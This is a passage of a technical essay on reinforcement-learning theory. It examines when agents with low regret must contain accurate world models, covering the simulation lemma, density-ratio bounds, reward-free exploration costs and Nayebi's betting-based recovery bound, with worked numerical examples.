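With so much less storage than it needs, a network is very unlikely to represent an optimal policy by luck. A network with B bits of storage can represent at most 2^B policies, so in a randomly chosen environment, the chance that at least one setting of its parameters is optimal is at most 2^B/|A|^|S|. For transcripts of three tokens, this chance is less than 1 in 2^(10¹⁶).

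This result doesn't settle the matter for text, because it assumes a uniform prior over environments and text is not a randomly chosen environment. Almost all environments under that prior are unstructured, in the sense that the effect of saying "yes" after one transcript has nothing to do with its effect after another. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior that stays the same when someone relabels the actions separately in each state. This extension still excludes worlds in which "yes" is known to have a consistent meaning. For continuous priors in general, |S| log₂|A| is only an upper limit.

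The five-state row shows how structure lowers the number of bits to be learned. If an agent is rewarded only at the right end, anyone who knows the layout knows that the best move from the middle, and from the position to its right, is "right", so at most three of the five bits remain to be learned. Text also has this kind of structure. Almost every transition in a growing transcript is impossible, but the uniform prior gives zero weight to environments with any impossible transition.

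The result also applies only to policies that are exactly optimal and have no memory. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry, which is the question that matters for a real network.

### Could structure rescue the uniform guarantee?

The best defense of uniform guarantees is that the world is structured. A calculator gets 10⁴⁰ sums right because they all follow one short rule. If the replies in a conversation also followed a manageable set of rules, a model that had learned those rules could be accurate in every state, including states it had never seen.

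*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers two hypotheses. Under the platonic representation hypothesis, models trained on enough varied data converge on the same representation of reality. If so, models trained in ever richer simulations would probably approach the function that generates reality, and agents trained this way should transfer to the real world automatically. Under Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, an agent is often "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" and can't represent the best action for every state.

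For a uniform guarantee, the structure has to be specific enough to carry accuracy from some states to all others. One form is low-rank dynamics. Suppose that every reply comes from a mixture of 50 fixed distributions μ₁, …, μ₅₀, and that only the weights depend on the transcript:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ wᵢ(s,a) μᵢ(s'), summed over i = 1, …, 50.

If a model has the right weights and each of its 50 distributions is within ε of the true one in total variation distance, then its error in any state is at most Σ wᵢ(s,a) ε = ε, because the weights sum to 1. Accuracy on 50 distributions therefore gives a uniform guarantee for all 10¹⁰⁰ transcripts. Theorem 1 also becomes far less demanding if each distribution occurs unmixed after some known transcript and action. The agent then needs low regret only on the goals for 50 × 100,000 = 5 million transitions, rather than 10¹¹⁰, although someone must still reset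 the transcript between tries.

If the model also has to estimate the weights, and its estimates are off by up to η in total variation distance, the bound becomes ε + η. But η is the largest error over all transcripts, so bounding it raises the original problem again. This fix works only if something guarantees the right weights for every transcript.

Factored dynamics are another form of structure, in which the state consists of many variables and the next value of each depends on only a few others. With 100 yes-or-no variables that each depend on three, there are about 10³⁰ states, but a model needs only 800 probabilities per action. If the variables change independently given the current state, the total variation error for the whole state is at most the sum of the errors for the individual variables, and this again holds in every state. But the sum can be large. If a grid of 10,000 cells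 follows a deterministic rule and a model gives each cell's correct next value a probability of 0.999, the model gives the correct next grid a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. The model's error is then nearly 1 in every state.

An agent can know the exact rule an environment follows and still be unable to predict its next state, because the current state is too large for the agent to store. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes such an environment. It is unbounded and consists of identical processes that follow a single local rule, each acting on a finite part of the state. The environment can simulate any agent of limited capacity within itself, so it is always bigger than the agent.

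It isn't known whether open-ended text has any structure of this kind. Some parts follow rules, such as arithmetic or the output of a program whose code is in the transcript. Other parts depend on separate facts, such as people's phone numbers, which can't be inferred from rules about the rest of the text. Language models have a structure that resembles low rank, since they typically compute the scores of all possible next tokens from a few thousand numbers, but this doesn't show that the people and websites they interact with have it too.

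An environment can also have few degrees of freedom and still be impractical to learn. Suppose a program replies to each message by encrypting it with a fixed 256-bit key. A model that contained this short key could predict every reply perfectly, but there is no known practical way to find a good modern cipher's key from examples. A learner could memorize every exchange it has seen and still do no better than guessing on a new message.

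Finally, the guarantee is uniform only if the structure holds in every state. Researchers can test the structure only on text they have collected or generated, and it may fit all of that text but still fail on a transcript nobody has produced.

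## When is accuracy on the visited states enough for planning?

A model that isn't accurate in every state can still predict how well a fixed policy will do, as long as it is accurate in the states that policy visits. Choosing a new policy requires accuracy in other states too, because the new policy might visit them.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the real environment. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced it while proving that an agent can learn to act almost optimally in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards from state s onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The highest possible value is 1/(1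 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95.

Suppose the model has the right rewards but the wrong transition probabilities, and let V̂ be the policy's value in the model. In both the model and the environment, the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the policy takes action a in state s, subtracting one equation from the other gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σ P̂(s'|s,a) [V̂(s') − V(s')] + γ Σ [P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] V(s').

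The second sum is the effect of one wrong prediction. The model puts a share e(s,a) of the probability on the wrong next states, where e(s,a) is the total variation error. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so the absolute value of this sum is at most e(s,a)/(1 − γ). The first sum is the average of the same value gap one step later.

For the uniform form, let D be the largest value gap in any state and ε the largest error for any state and action. The average gap one step later is at most D, so D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), and therefore

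D ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

The weighted form differs in one step of the proof. Instead of replacing the average over next states with the maximum D, it keeps the average and applies the same equation to the gap at the next state, then the one after that, and so on. Each round adds the errors at one more time step, weighted by the probability that the policy is in each state at that time and by another factor of γ. These weights add up to the discounted visitation distribution, so

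|V̂(s₀) − V(s₀)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · Σ d(s,a) e(s,a),

where s₀ is the starting state.

Here d(s,a) counts the visits the policy would make in the model. Swapping the model and the environment in the proof gives the same bound with real visits, and *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) proves an exact equation of this kind. Simulated visits can be collected without acting in the environment, but measuring the model's error on them may require data from states the real agent never reaches. Data from a running agent gives the real visits directly.

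The states can also be whole histories. *Memphis* (2026), a case study that turns an AI agent's real-world attempt at a task into a simulated one, proves a version of the bound in which the history contains every message, payment and delivery so far. It doesn't estimate the errors at each step, so the bound gives no numerical guarantee.

### How small the error has to be

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) proves the weighted form with a constant of 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 760 for γ = 0.95. Values can't differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only if the weighted error is below 20/760, or about 0.026. The derivation above uses the fact that values are never negative, which halves the constant to 380 and raises the threshold to 0.053. But a constant guess of 10 is never off by more than 10, and the bound improves on that guess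 only if the weighted error is below 0.026.

Longer horizons make this harder. With γ = 0.99, values range up to 100, but Rigter and colleagues' constant is 19,800, so the threshold falls to 0.005.

In the earlier 100-state environment, the policy spends 0.1% of its time in the one state the model gets wrong. If 0.1% is the discounted share of time, the weighted bound on the value error is 380 × 0.001 = 0.38, out of a possible 20. The uniform bound is 380 × 1 = 380, which is vacuous because the error can't exceed 20.

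Part of the problem with the uniform bound is the way its proof counts errors. It adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, which can eventually add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the probability on which the model and the environment still agree. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, which leads to the bound

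1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For γ = 0.95, the two uniform bounds compare as follows:

| Largest error ε | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 13.1 |

Lobel and Parr use a two-state environment to prove that no better bound is possible from the largest error alone. In the real environment, the agent stays in the first state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it moves to the second state, which gives no reward, with probability ε per step. With ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95, the real value is 20 and the model's is 10.3, so a 5% error per step makes the model underestimate the value by almost half.

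The bound weighted by the model's visits is exact in this example. Because of the leak, the first state has a weight of only 0.513 in the model, so the weighted error is 0.0256. Multiplying by 380 gives 9.7, the true gap. The weighting prevents the overcounting because the model can't mispredict the policy in the first state again once the policy has left it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that better guarantees have to come from changing how models learn, because tighter analysis of the lemma can improve them little further.

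### Choosing a policy with the model

A planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model. Call the difference in real value between the best policy and the planned one the shortfall. (Papers in this area usually call this regret, but it is a difference, not a fraction of the best value.) The planned policy looks at least as good as the best one in the model. It can therefore be worse in reality only to the extent that the model underrates the best policy or overrates the planned one. Applying the lemma to each policy gives

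shortfall ≤ 380 × (average error over the best policy's visits + average error over the planned policy's visits).

If both averages are 0.005, the shortfall is at most 3.8.

This can be pessimistic, because a planner only needs the model to rank policies correctly. If a model underestimates every policy's value by the same large amount, the planner still chooses the right policy. Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two simulated walking and running tasks, with 45 policies for each. The model ranked about 98% of policy pairs correctly on one task and 90% on the other, ignoring ties (Kendall's τ of 0.96 and 0.80).

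A bigger problem is that the argument is circular. The planned policy depends on the model, so the states it visits depend on the model's errors. In the five-state row, suppose a model learns only from the agent that always moves right. It predicts the effect of "right" correctly, but it has no data on "left" and wrongly predicts that "left" always works. The goal is again to reach either end and be in the middle on the next step, which the agent achieves by stepping off that end. The planner keeps moving left and succeeds with probability 0.6, although an agent that keeps moving right succeeds with probability 0.8. The model's error is zero when weighted by the data, but 0.4 at every step the planned policy takes.

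If the model had predicted that "left" never works, its error would have been even larger, but the planner would have kept moving right, which is optimal. A planner avoids unfamiliar states whose value the model underestimates and seeks out those whose value it overestimates. A strong optimizer will search many policies and find the one the model overestimates most.

One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data. In Luo and colleagues' survey, the bound for such a policy includes the term 2√2/(1 − γ)² · √κ, where κ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. With γ = 0.95, κ must be below 1/3,200 to keep this term under 20. No action's probability can then differ between the two policies by more than about 1.25 percentage points in any state, which leaves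 little room for improvement.

### From one set of weights to another

A more flexible approach is to limit how much more often the new policy visits a state than the data does. Let p be the distribution of states and actions in the data, and q the distribution for a new policy. If q(s,a) is at most C times p(s,a) for every state and action, then

Σ q(s,a) e(s,a) ≤ C Σ p(s,a) e(s,a).

The bound holds because errors are never negative, so replacing each q(s,a) with C·p(s,a), which is at least as large, cannot decrease the sum. The bound is called the change-of-measure inequality, and the smallest C that works is the largest value of the density ratio q(s,a)/p(s,a).

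C gives a scale between the two kinds of guarantee. When C = 1, the new distribution has to equal the old one, because both sum to 1, and the guarantee is the plain average. As C grows, the new policy can spend more of its time where the model is worst. In the 100-state example:

| C | Largest share of time in the bad state | Largest average error | Bound on the value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.38 |
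| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 | 380 |

The last row is the uniform guarantee. The bound becomes vacuous when C reaches about 53, at which point the policy could spend 5.3% of its time in the bad state.

A guarantee for every policy with a density ratio of at most C covers the average error over the worst 1/C of the data. With no limit on C, it covers the largest error at any state-action pair in the data. It doesn't cover pairs with no data, however large C is, because C times a data probability of zero is still zero.

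The inequality still contains a worst-case condition, because the bound on the ratio has to hold for every state and action. But this condition concerns which states and actions the policy visits, so the model only needs to be accurate on average.

### Training on the planner's own visits

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used density ratios to deal with the circularity. They assume an exploration distribution, a source of states and actions to learn from, such as demonstrations by a human expert. The simplest method samples transitions from this distribution, fits a model to them and plans with it. Let c(π) be the largest density ratio between a policy π's real visits and the exploration distribution. If the planner finds the best policy in the model, its shortfall against any comparison policy is at most

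380 × [c(planned) + c(comparison)] × (average error over the exploration distribution).

Ross and Bagnell show that this bound is tight. The ratio for the comparison policy is unavoidable, because no learner can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there is little data. The ratio for the planned policy is the main weakness, because nobody knows which policy the planner will choose until the model exists. The safe option is to explore all states and actions equally, but then each ratio can be as large as the number of state-action pairs. With 100 states and two actions, both ratios could be 200, and the bound would be vacuous unless the average error was below about 0.00013.

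Their solution alternates between planning and collecting data. In each round, half the new data comes from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy in the real environment. The model then learns from all the data so far, and the planner uses the updated model to choose the next policy.

The reason this helps takes only a few lines. In a given round, let a be the model's average error over the exploration distribution and b its average error over the current policy's visits. The error on that round's mixture of data is (a + b)/2. By the change-of-measure inequality, the error over the comparison policy's visits is at most c·a, where c is the comparison policy's density ratio. A largest density ratio is never below 1, so

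c·a + b ≤ c(a + b) = 2c × (error on the mixture).

The shortfall is therefore at most 760 × c × (error on the mixture), and this bound no longer depends on the planned policy's own ratio. If the exploration distribution covers a good policy with c = 2 and the error is 0.001, the shortfall against that policy is at most 1.52.

This bound applies to the average over all rounds, so it holds for the best policy of the run or for one picked at random from the rounds, but not necessarily for the last one. The error also has to be low on data that keeps changing, so Ross and Bagnell use online learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Because total variation error can't be computed from sampled transitions, these methods minimize a prediction loss that bounds it. Either the procedure finds good policies, or no model of the chosen type predicts the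 collected data well.

In tests on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state, the method learned to hover and to fly a "nose-in funnel" (circling a point while facing it) with each of three exploration distributions. Learning from a single fixed distribution produced a good hover with only one of the three. A third method, which used expert data in the first round and only its own flights afterwards, improved at first and then stalled. Continuing to add exploration data matters because the model could otherwise become accurate only around a mediocre policy, and the planner would then have no basis for choosing a better one.

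### Covering every task but not every state

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee depends on an exploration distribution that already covers a good policy. If the agent doesn't yet know its task, that distribution has to cover a good policy for every possible task.

One way to express this is with a maximum over policies instead of states. Rigter and colleagues consider the policy that would encounter the largest average model error, and show that the shortfall for any reward function is at most 4γ/(1 − γ)² times that error. A state's error contributes to this bound only to the extent that some policy can visit the state. If no policy can spend more than 0.1% of its time in the bad state of the 100-state example, the error in the bound is still only 0.001.

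*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows how to collect the data for such a guarantee. The agent first explores without rewards for a number of episodes, each H steps long. It must then find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it is given, using only the data it collected.

Some states are so hard to reach that even careful exploration would not produce enough data on them. Jin and colleagues therefore define a state as δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their toy example, one state can be reached with probability at most 10⁻⁶, so it is insignificant for δ = 10⁻⁵.

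Whether a state is significant depends on the best policy for reaching it, not on the agent's usual behavior. An agent that moves at random almost never reaches the far end of Kakade and Langford's 50-state chain, but an agent that always moves right gets there in 49 steps. The far end is therefore significant if episodes are long enough, but not if they last only 20 steps. The goals in Theorem 1 have no deadline, so the theorem makes no exception for states that take many steps to reach.

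Ignoring insignificant states is safe because they can contribute little to any policy's value. Any policy has a probability below δ of being in a given insignificant state at a given step, and a wrong prediction there changes the value by at most H. Over S states and H steps, the total error is at most H²Sδ. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), where ε is the desired accuracy in value, so the total is at most ε/2. With 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, which is 1% of the maximum value of 20, δ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The guarantee then does not limit the model's error in states that no policy would reach as often as once in 400,000 episodes.

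To explore, the algorithm takes each state and step in turn, assigns a reward only for being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that reach it. Running a random mixture of these policies produces data whose density ratio is at most 2SAH for every policy and every significant state, where A is the number of actions. In the example, with two actions, this gives C = 8,000. With C this large, the plain change-of-measure bound is useful only if the model's average error is tiny, which is why exploration takes so much data.

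Ignoring constants and logarithms, the cost in episodes is

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε.

Theorists usually quote only the first term because it dominates when ε is small enough. In the example, however, the first term is 1.6 × 10¹² episodes and the second is about 10¹⁸. Later work reduced both terms. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, list a 2021 result by Ménard and colleagues that requires only H³S²A/ε² episodes, or 4 × 10⁹ in the example. Ridel and Cohen prove that when transition probabilities can differ from step to step, no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

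Their own algorithm replaces the separate search for each state with a single run that rewards the agent for going where it has been least often. For arbitrary rewards, its bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes, slightly worse than Ménard and colleagues'. It improves more on earlier work when the reward function comes from a limited set fixed in advance, because the main term is then H³SA/ε², without the extra factor of S. They also define the significance of a state and action by how often the exploration policy itself visits them, and prove that every other policy is unlikely to reach any that are not significant.

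The extra factor of S comes from covering every reward function. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, estimates that this coverage is worthwhile once an agent faces more tasks than there are states, if the alternative is to explore afresh for each task. But if the tasks don't depend on the exploration data, the agent can reuse the same data for all of them. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a bound for this case that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Covering every reward function is therefore most useful when someone chooses tasks after seeing the data, for example by adjusting a reward repeatedly until the agent behaves as intended.

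The S² factor in the sample complexity makes the guarantee impractical for text, since 10¹⁰⁰ transcripts of 20 tokens would give a factor of 10²⁰⁰. Significance also stops being a useful way to decide which transcripts to ignore. If the other party contributes ten of the 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 as before, no policy reaches any particular transcript with a probability above 10⁻¹⁰, although every conversation produces one. Rare states are safe to ignore only if there are few enough of them, so Jin and colleagues' threshold δ has to shrink as S grows. With 10¹⁰⁰ states, the threshold would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and every transcript that can occur in this example would count as significant.

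## Does a low average regret still force a world model?

The theorem that covers every goal gives no guarantee for an agent that fails completely on even one achievable goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested whether their method still recovers a good model when the agent's regret is low only on average. It worked fairly well in a small environment, and Nayebi later proved a bound for this case. But in a large environment, even an agent that knows nothing about the transition probabilities can have very low average regret.

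### An experiment with agents that fail some goals

Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of 11 training lengths, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. Each agent learned a model from those steps and planned with it.

The observer used simpler goals than those in the proof. For each transition, it first asked the agent to produce either one success or one failure, which showed whether the agent treated the transition as more likely than not. If so, the observer offered a choice between a fixed number of successes in a row and k failures in a row, and raised k until the agent chose the successes. The estimate was the probability at which the two streaks would be about equally likely. For transitions the agent treated as unlikely,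 successes and failures swapped roles.

Although the agents failed some goals completely at every training length and depth, the recovered models were fairly accurate, with mean errors between 0.171 and 0.031. Richens and colleagues estimated the greatest depth n at which each agent's average regret was at most 0.04. Across agents, the mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in their worst-case bound.

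An agent can fail a goal almost completely and still have a good model. Suppose a transition has probability 0.5, but the agent's model gives 0.52. When the agent must choose between 300 successes in a row and k failures in a row, it chooses the failures up to k = 267 and the successes at k = 268. The last choice has a regret of almost exactly 1, because 300 successes in a row are 2³² (about 4 billion) times less likely than 268 failures in a row. But all the earlier choices were right, so the average regret is about 0.004, and the probability recovered from the agent's choices is 0.52.

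The 1/√n trend compares agents with different amounts of training. For agents with the same training, deeper goals soon stop reducing the error. With 10,000 training steps, the mean error falls from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and stays at 0.031 from depth 200 to depth 600. Most of the remaining error is probably in the agent's own model. At depth 600, agents with 20 times more training data have a fifth of the error (0.031 instead of 0.155), close to the factor of √20 ≈ 4.5 expected from counting outcomes.

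These agents were built around a model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that an agent without a built-in model must learn one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) has some evidence on this from agents that learn only Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. In one test, a simulated two-jointed arm learned to reach four target positions. Models extracted from agents that earned more reward tended to be more accurate, and a policy trained inside an extracted model was close to optimal on all three test tasks.

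### Comparison with a model that predicts zero

For any state and action, the probabilities of the 20 next states sum to 1, so their mean is 0.05. A model that gives every transition a probability of zero therefore has a mean error of 0.05. This "zero model" contains no information about the environment, and its probabilities don't sum to 1.

Richens and colleagues' results look weaker against this baseline. Their table covers 110 combinations of training length and goal depth, and the mean error is below 0.05 in only 55. At depth 10 the error is always above 0.05, and with 3,000 training steps or fewer it is not below 0.05 at any depth. The lowest mean error, 0.031, is 38% below the baseline.

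This comparison depends on which transitions the average includes. Richens and colleagues describe the average as covering all combinations of state, action and outcome, but their numbers fit an average over only the possible outcomes much better. With 10,000 training steps and 100 state-action pairs, an agent sees each pair about 100 times. If each pair has five equally likely outcomes and the agent estimates their probabilities by counting, its expected error is about 0.032 for each possible outcome and zero for each impossible one. The average over all 20 next states would be 0.008, far below the reported 0.031. With 2,000 steps, the same calculation gives 0.07 for the possible outcomes, close to the reported 0.072.

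If the average leaves out impossible outcomes, the zero model's error is at least 0.2, because it is the average of at most five probabilities that sum to 1. Every recovered model in the experiment then has a lower error than the zero model.

Lu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a similar environment, also with 20 states and 5 actions. They scored 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so predicting zero was always wrong by at least 0.05. As the goals got deeper, the error fell for transitions that passed their certification test but stayed high for the rest, a difference that a single average over both groups would hide.

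### Regret as the cost of a wrong bet

Nayebi's proof uses the same diagnostic goals as Richens and colleagues' proof and treats the agent's opening move as a bet on the number of successes in N tries (a goal depth of 2N + 1). The agent bets on either "rarely", meaning at most k successes, or "often", meaning more than k, and it may choose at random.

Let u₁ be the chance of success after betting "rarely" and u₂ the chance after betting "often". If "rarely" is the better bet and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its overall chance of success is

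(1 − w)u₁ + wu₂ = u₁ − w(u₁ − u₂).

The best achievable chance is u₁, so dividing by u₁ and subtracting the result from 1 gives a regret of w(u₁ − u₂)/u₁. The same argument works when "often" is better, so in general

regret = w · |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂).

By Nayebi's betting lemma, regret is the probability of the wrong bet times the relative gap between the two bets. In the earlier example with 50 tries and a transition probability of 0.8, the chance of winning at k = 39 is 0.416 for "rarely" and 0.584 for "often". The relative gap is 0.29, so an agent that bets wrongly 30% of the time has a regret of only 0.09. At k = 20, "often" is almost certain to win, so the relative gap is close to 1 and the same agent has a regret of 0.30.

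The two chances add up to 1, so they can be written as ½ + m and ½ − m, where m is the margin. The relative gap is then 4m/(1 + 2m), which increases with m. Whenever the margin is at least γ, therefore,

w ≤ regret / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For γ = 0.25, the better bet has at least a 75% chance of winning and c(γ) is 2/3, so the agent's probability of betting wrongly is at most 1.5 times its regret. When the margin is close to zero, a wrong bet adds almost nothing to regret, so it is hard to infer the agent's choice from its regret.

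An agent can also fail after the right opening move, for example by never returning to the state where it has to try the transition. Such failures only add to its regret, so the upper limit on w still holds.

### From bets to transition probabilities

Richens and colleagues' proof looks for the single threshold at which a deterministic agent changes its bet. An agent that randomizes may have no such threshold, so Nayebi adds up its choices at all thresholds instead. If qₖ is the probability that the agent bets "rarely" at threshold k, the estimate is

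P̂ = [ Σ (1 − qₖ) − ½ ] / N, summed over k = 0, 1, …, N,

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1.

A perfect agent bets "often" at every threshold below the median number of successes and "rarely" at every other threshold, so the sum equals the median. With 50 tries and P = 0.8, the median is 40 and the estimate is 39.5/50 = 0.79. If the agent makes the wrong bet 10% of the time at every threshold, the sum falls to 37.1 and the estimate to 0.73, with an average regret of about 0.09. An agent that chooses every bet by coin flip gives an estimate of exactly 0.5 for every transition.

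The sum can differ from the median by at most the total probability of wrong bets. To limit that total, Nayebi splits the thresholds into two groups. At those with a margin below γ, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the agent always bets wrongly. Chebyshev's inequality shows that there are at most

2t_γ √(NP(1 − P)) + 2

of these, where t_γ = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). At the remaining thresholds, the betting lemma limits the probability of a wrong bet to the regret divided by c(γ). In the example with γ = 0.25, the formula allows 11 thresholds with small margins, although there are really only four.

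Dividing by N and averaging over transitions gives Nayebi's theorem. Suppose the agent's average regret is at most δ̄, with equal weight on every state, action, next state and threshold. Then for any γ between 0 and ½,

average |P̂ − P| ≤ 2t_γ · average √(P(1 − P)/N) + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/N).

The terms in O(1/N) come from rounding and from the difference between the median and the mean, and the proof shows that they add up to about 3.5/N. The choice of γ is a trade-off between the first two terms:

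| γ | c(γ) | t_γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 3.00 |

Suppose an environment has 20 states and every action has five equally likely outcomes. With 10,000 tries, an average regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.25, the three terms are 0.0035, 0.0150 and 0.0004. The mean error is at most 0.019, well below the zero model's error of 0.05. Most of the bound comes from the regret, so more tries would hardly improve it.

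A single failure now barely weakens the bound. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, there are 102,000 diagnostic goals. If the agent fails completely on one of them, its average regret rises by about 0.00001 and the bound by about 0.000015. Nayebi still assumes that the environment is communicating, so the theorem doesn't apply to a growing transcript.

The recovered probabilities describe what happens when the agent takes an action, but Nayebi points out that even exact probabilities leave some causal questions open. In the five-state row, "right" works with probability 0.8 and "left" with probability 0.6. These two numbers don't determine how often "right" would have worked on the occasions when "left" fails, which could be anywhere from half the time to always.

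### An agent that always bets "rarely"

Nayebi remarks that the theorem doesn't depend on the size of the goal family, and its bound doesn't include the number of states or goals. But in a large environment, most transitions are rare or impossible, so "rarely" is nearly always the right bet, and an agent can do very well on average by making it every time.

The following derivation is not in Nayebi's paper, but it uses only the paper's definitions. Let X be the number of successes in N tries, and let Q = Pr(X > k) be the chance that "often" wins at threshold k. If Q is at most ½, then "rarely" is at least as good a bet and the agent has no regret. Otherwise its regret is

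1 − (1 − Q)/Q = 2 − 1/Q ≤ Q,

where the last step holds because Q + 1/Q is never less than 2. The regret at threshold k is therefore at most Pr(X > k) in both cases. Summed over all thresholds, these probabilities equal the expected number of successes, which is NP. There are N + 1 thresholds, so the average regret for this transition is at most

NP/(N + 1) ≤ P.

For each state and action, the probabilities of all next states sum to 1, so their average is 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. The agent's average regret over all diagnostic goals is therefore below 1/|S|, and close to it when N is large enough. For example, with 20 states, five equally likely outcomes and 50 tries, the average regret is 0.041, while 1/|S| is 0.05.

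The estimator recovers nothing from this agent. Every qₖ is 1, so the sum is 0 and the estimate, −½/N, is clipped to 0. The estimator therefore returns the zero model, whose mean error is exactly 1/|S|.

Cifuentes observes that moving at random is optimal after the opening move, so the agent doesn't need to know how the environment is laid out either. It can ignore the goal, make the same opening move every time, and then move at random. In an environment with a million states, its average regret is below one millionth.

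A better proof therefore can't remove the problem. If a theorem assumes only that the average regret on these goals is at most 1/|S|, this agent satisfies the assumption, and the estimator returns the zero model. Nayebi recognizes the danger of constant bets in the results for agents with incomplete observations. Those results add a condition that each bet must be clearly right for some minimum share of the tests. The theorem for fully observed environments has no such condition. If it did, the minimum share could be at most about 1/|S|, because "often" is the better bet on only about that share of the diagnostic goals.

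### What it takes to beat the zero model

For the theorem to guarantee something better than the zero model, its bound has to be below 1/|S|. Each term must therefore be below 1/|S| on its own. For the regret term, this means

δ̄ < c(γ)/|S|.

The first term depends on how widely the next states are spread. The average of √(P(1 − P)) is largest when all |S| next states are equally likely, in which case it is just under 1/√|S|. The term is then about 2t_γ/√(N|S|), and it is below 1/|S| only if

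N > 4t_γ²|S|.

For γ = 0.25, the two conditions are:

| Number of states | Tries must exceed | Average regret must be below | Limit on regret when always betting "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.00067 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 million | 0.00000067 | 0.000001 |

With a million states, the agent must therefore handle goals with a depth of over 24 million and have an average regret below 7 in 10 million. Meeting both conditions is still not enough, because the bound is the sum of its terms. If γ stays at 0.25, even a perfect agent needs about 18 million tries before the whole bound is below one in a million.

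Nayebi also gives a simpler version of the bound, with t_γ/√N as its first term. This version replaces P(1 − P) with its maximum of ¼ for every transition, which makes the bound much looser when most transitions are impossible. For a million states, it requires more than 3 trillion tries to beat the zero model.

Fewer tries are needed if each action has only a few possible outcomes. With K equally likely next states, the first term is below 1/|S| once N exceeds 4t_γ²(K − 1), regardless of the number of states. For K = 5 and γ = 0.25, that threshold is 48 tries. The remaining 3.5/N term still requires more than 3.5 million tries in an environment with a million states. A more careful proof could probably reduce this number, because a perfect agent's estimate for an impossible transition is exactly 0.

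The condition on regret can't be relaxed in this way. Because c(γ) is below 1 for every allowed γ, the average regret has to be below 1/|S|, even if each action has only two possible outcomes.

Beating the zero model is also a low standard. Suppose we want the errors for each state and action to sum to 0.2 on average, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.1. The mean error must be 0.2/|S|, a fifth of the zero model's. With a million states and γ = 0.25, the regret must be below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the next states are widely spread, the first term alone requires 300 million tries.

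### Equal weights are not visitation weights

Averaging solves the problem of a single failure, but the guarantee still depends on the number of states, because every transition gets the same weight whether or not the agent ever encounters it. As a result, the theorem's average can hardly distinguish an agent that knows everything about the states it visits from one that knows nothing. Suppose an agent spends all its time in 100 of a million states. It bets perfectly on every transition out of those states and always bets "rarely" on the rest. If the states are otherwise similar, its average regret is only about 0.01% lower than that of the agent that always bets "rarely".

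Weighting states and actions by the agent's visits would make this agent's knowledge count, but it wouldn't expose the agent that always bets "rarely". That agent's average regret is at most 1/|S| for each state and action separately, so the limit still holds however they are weighted. Exposing that agent also requires changing the weights on next states.

One option is to weight each transition by how often it occurs, by multiplying the visitation weight d(s,a) by P(s'|s,a). For a given state and action, the limit on regret from always betting "rarely" then becomes the sum of P² over next states, instead of 1/|S|. With five equally likely outcomes, this limit is 0.2 in an environment of any size, and the agent's regret approaches it as the number of tries grows. An average regret of 0.01 on deep goals would therefore rule out an agent that always bets "rarely". With 1,000 equally likely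 outcomes, however, the limit is 0.001, so an agent with no world model can still have very low regret.

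## What follows when the weights are the histories and tasks an agent meets?

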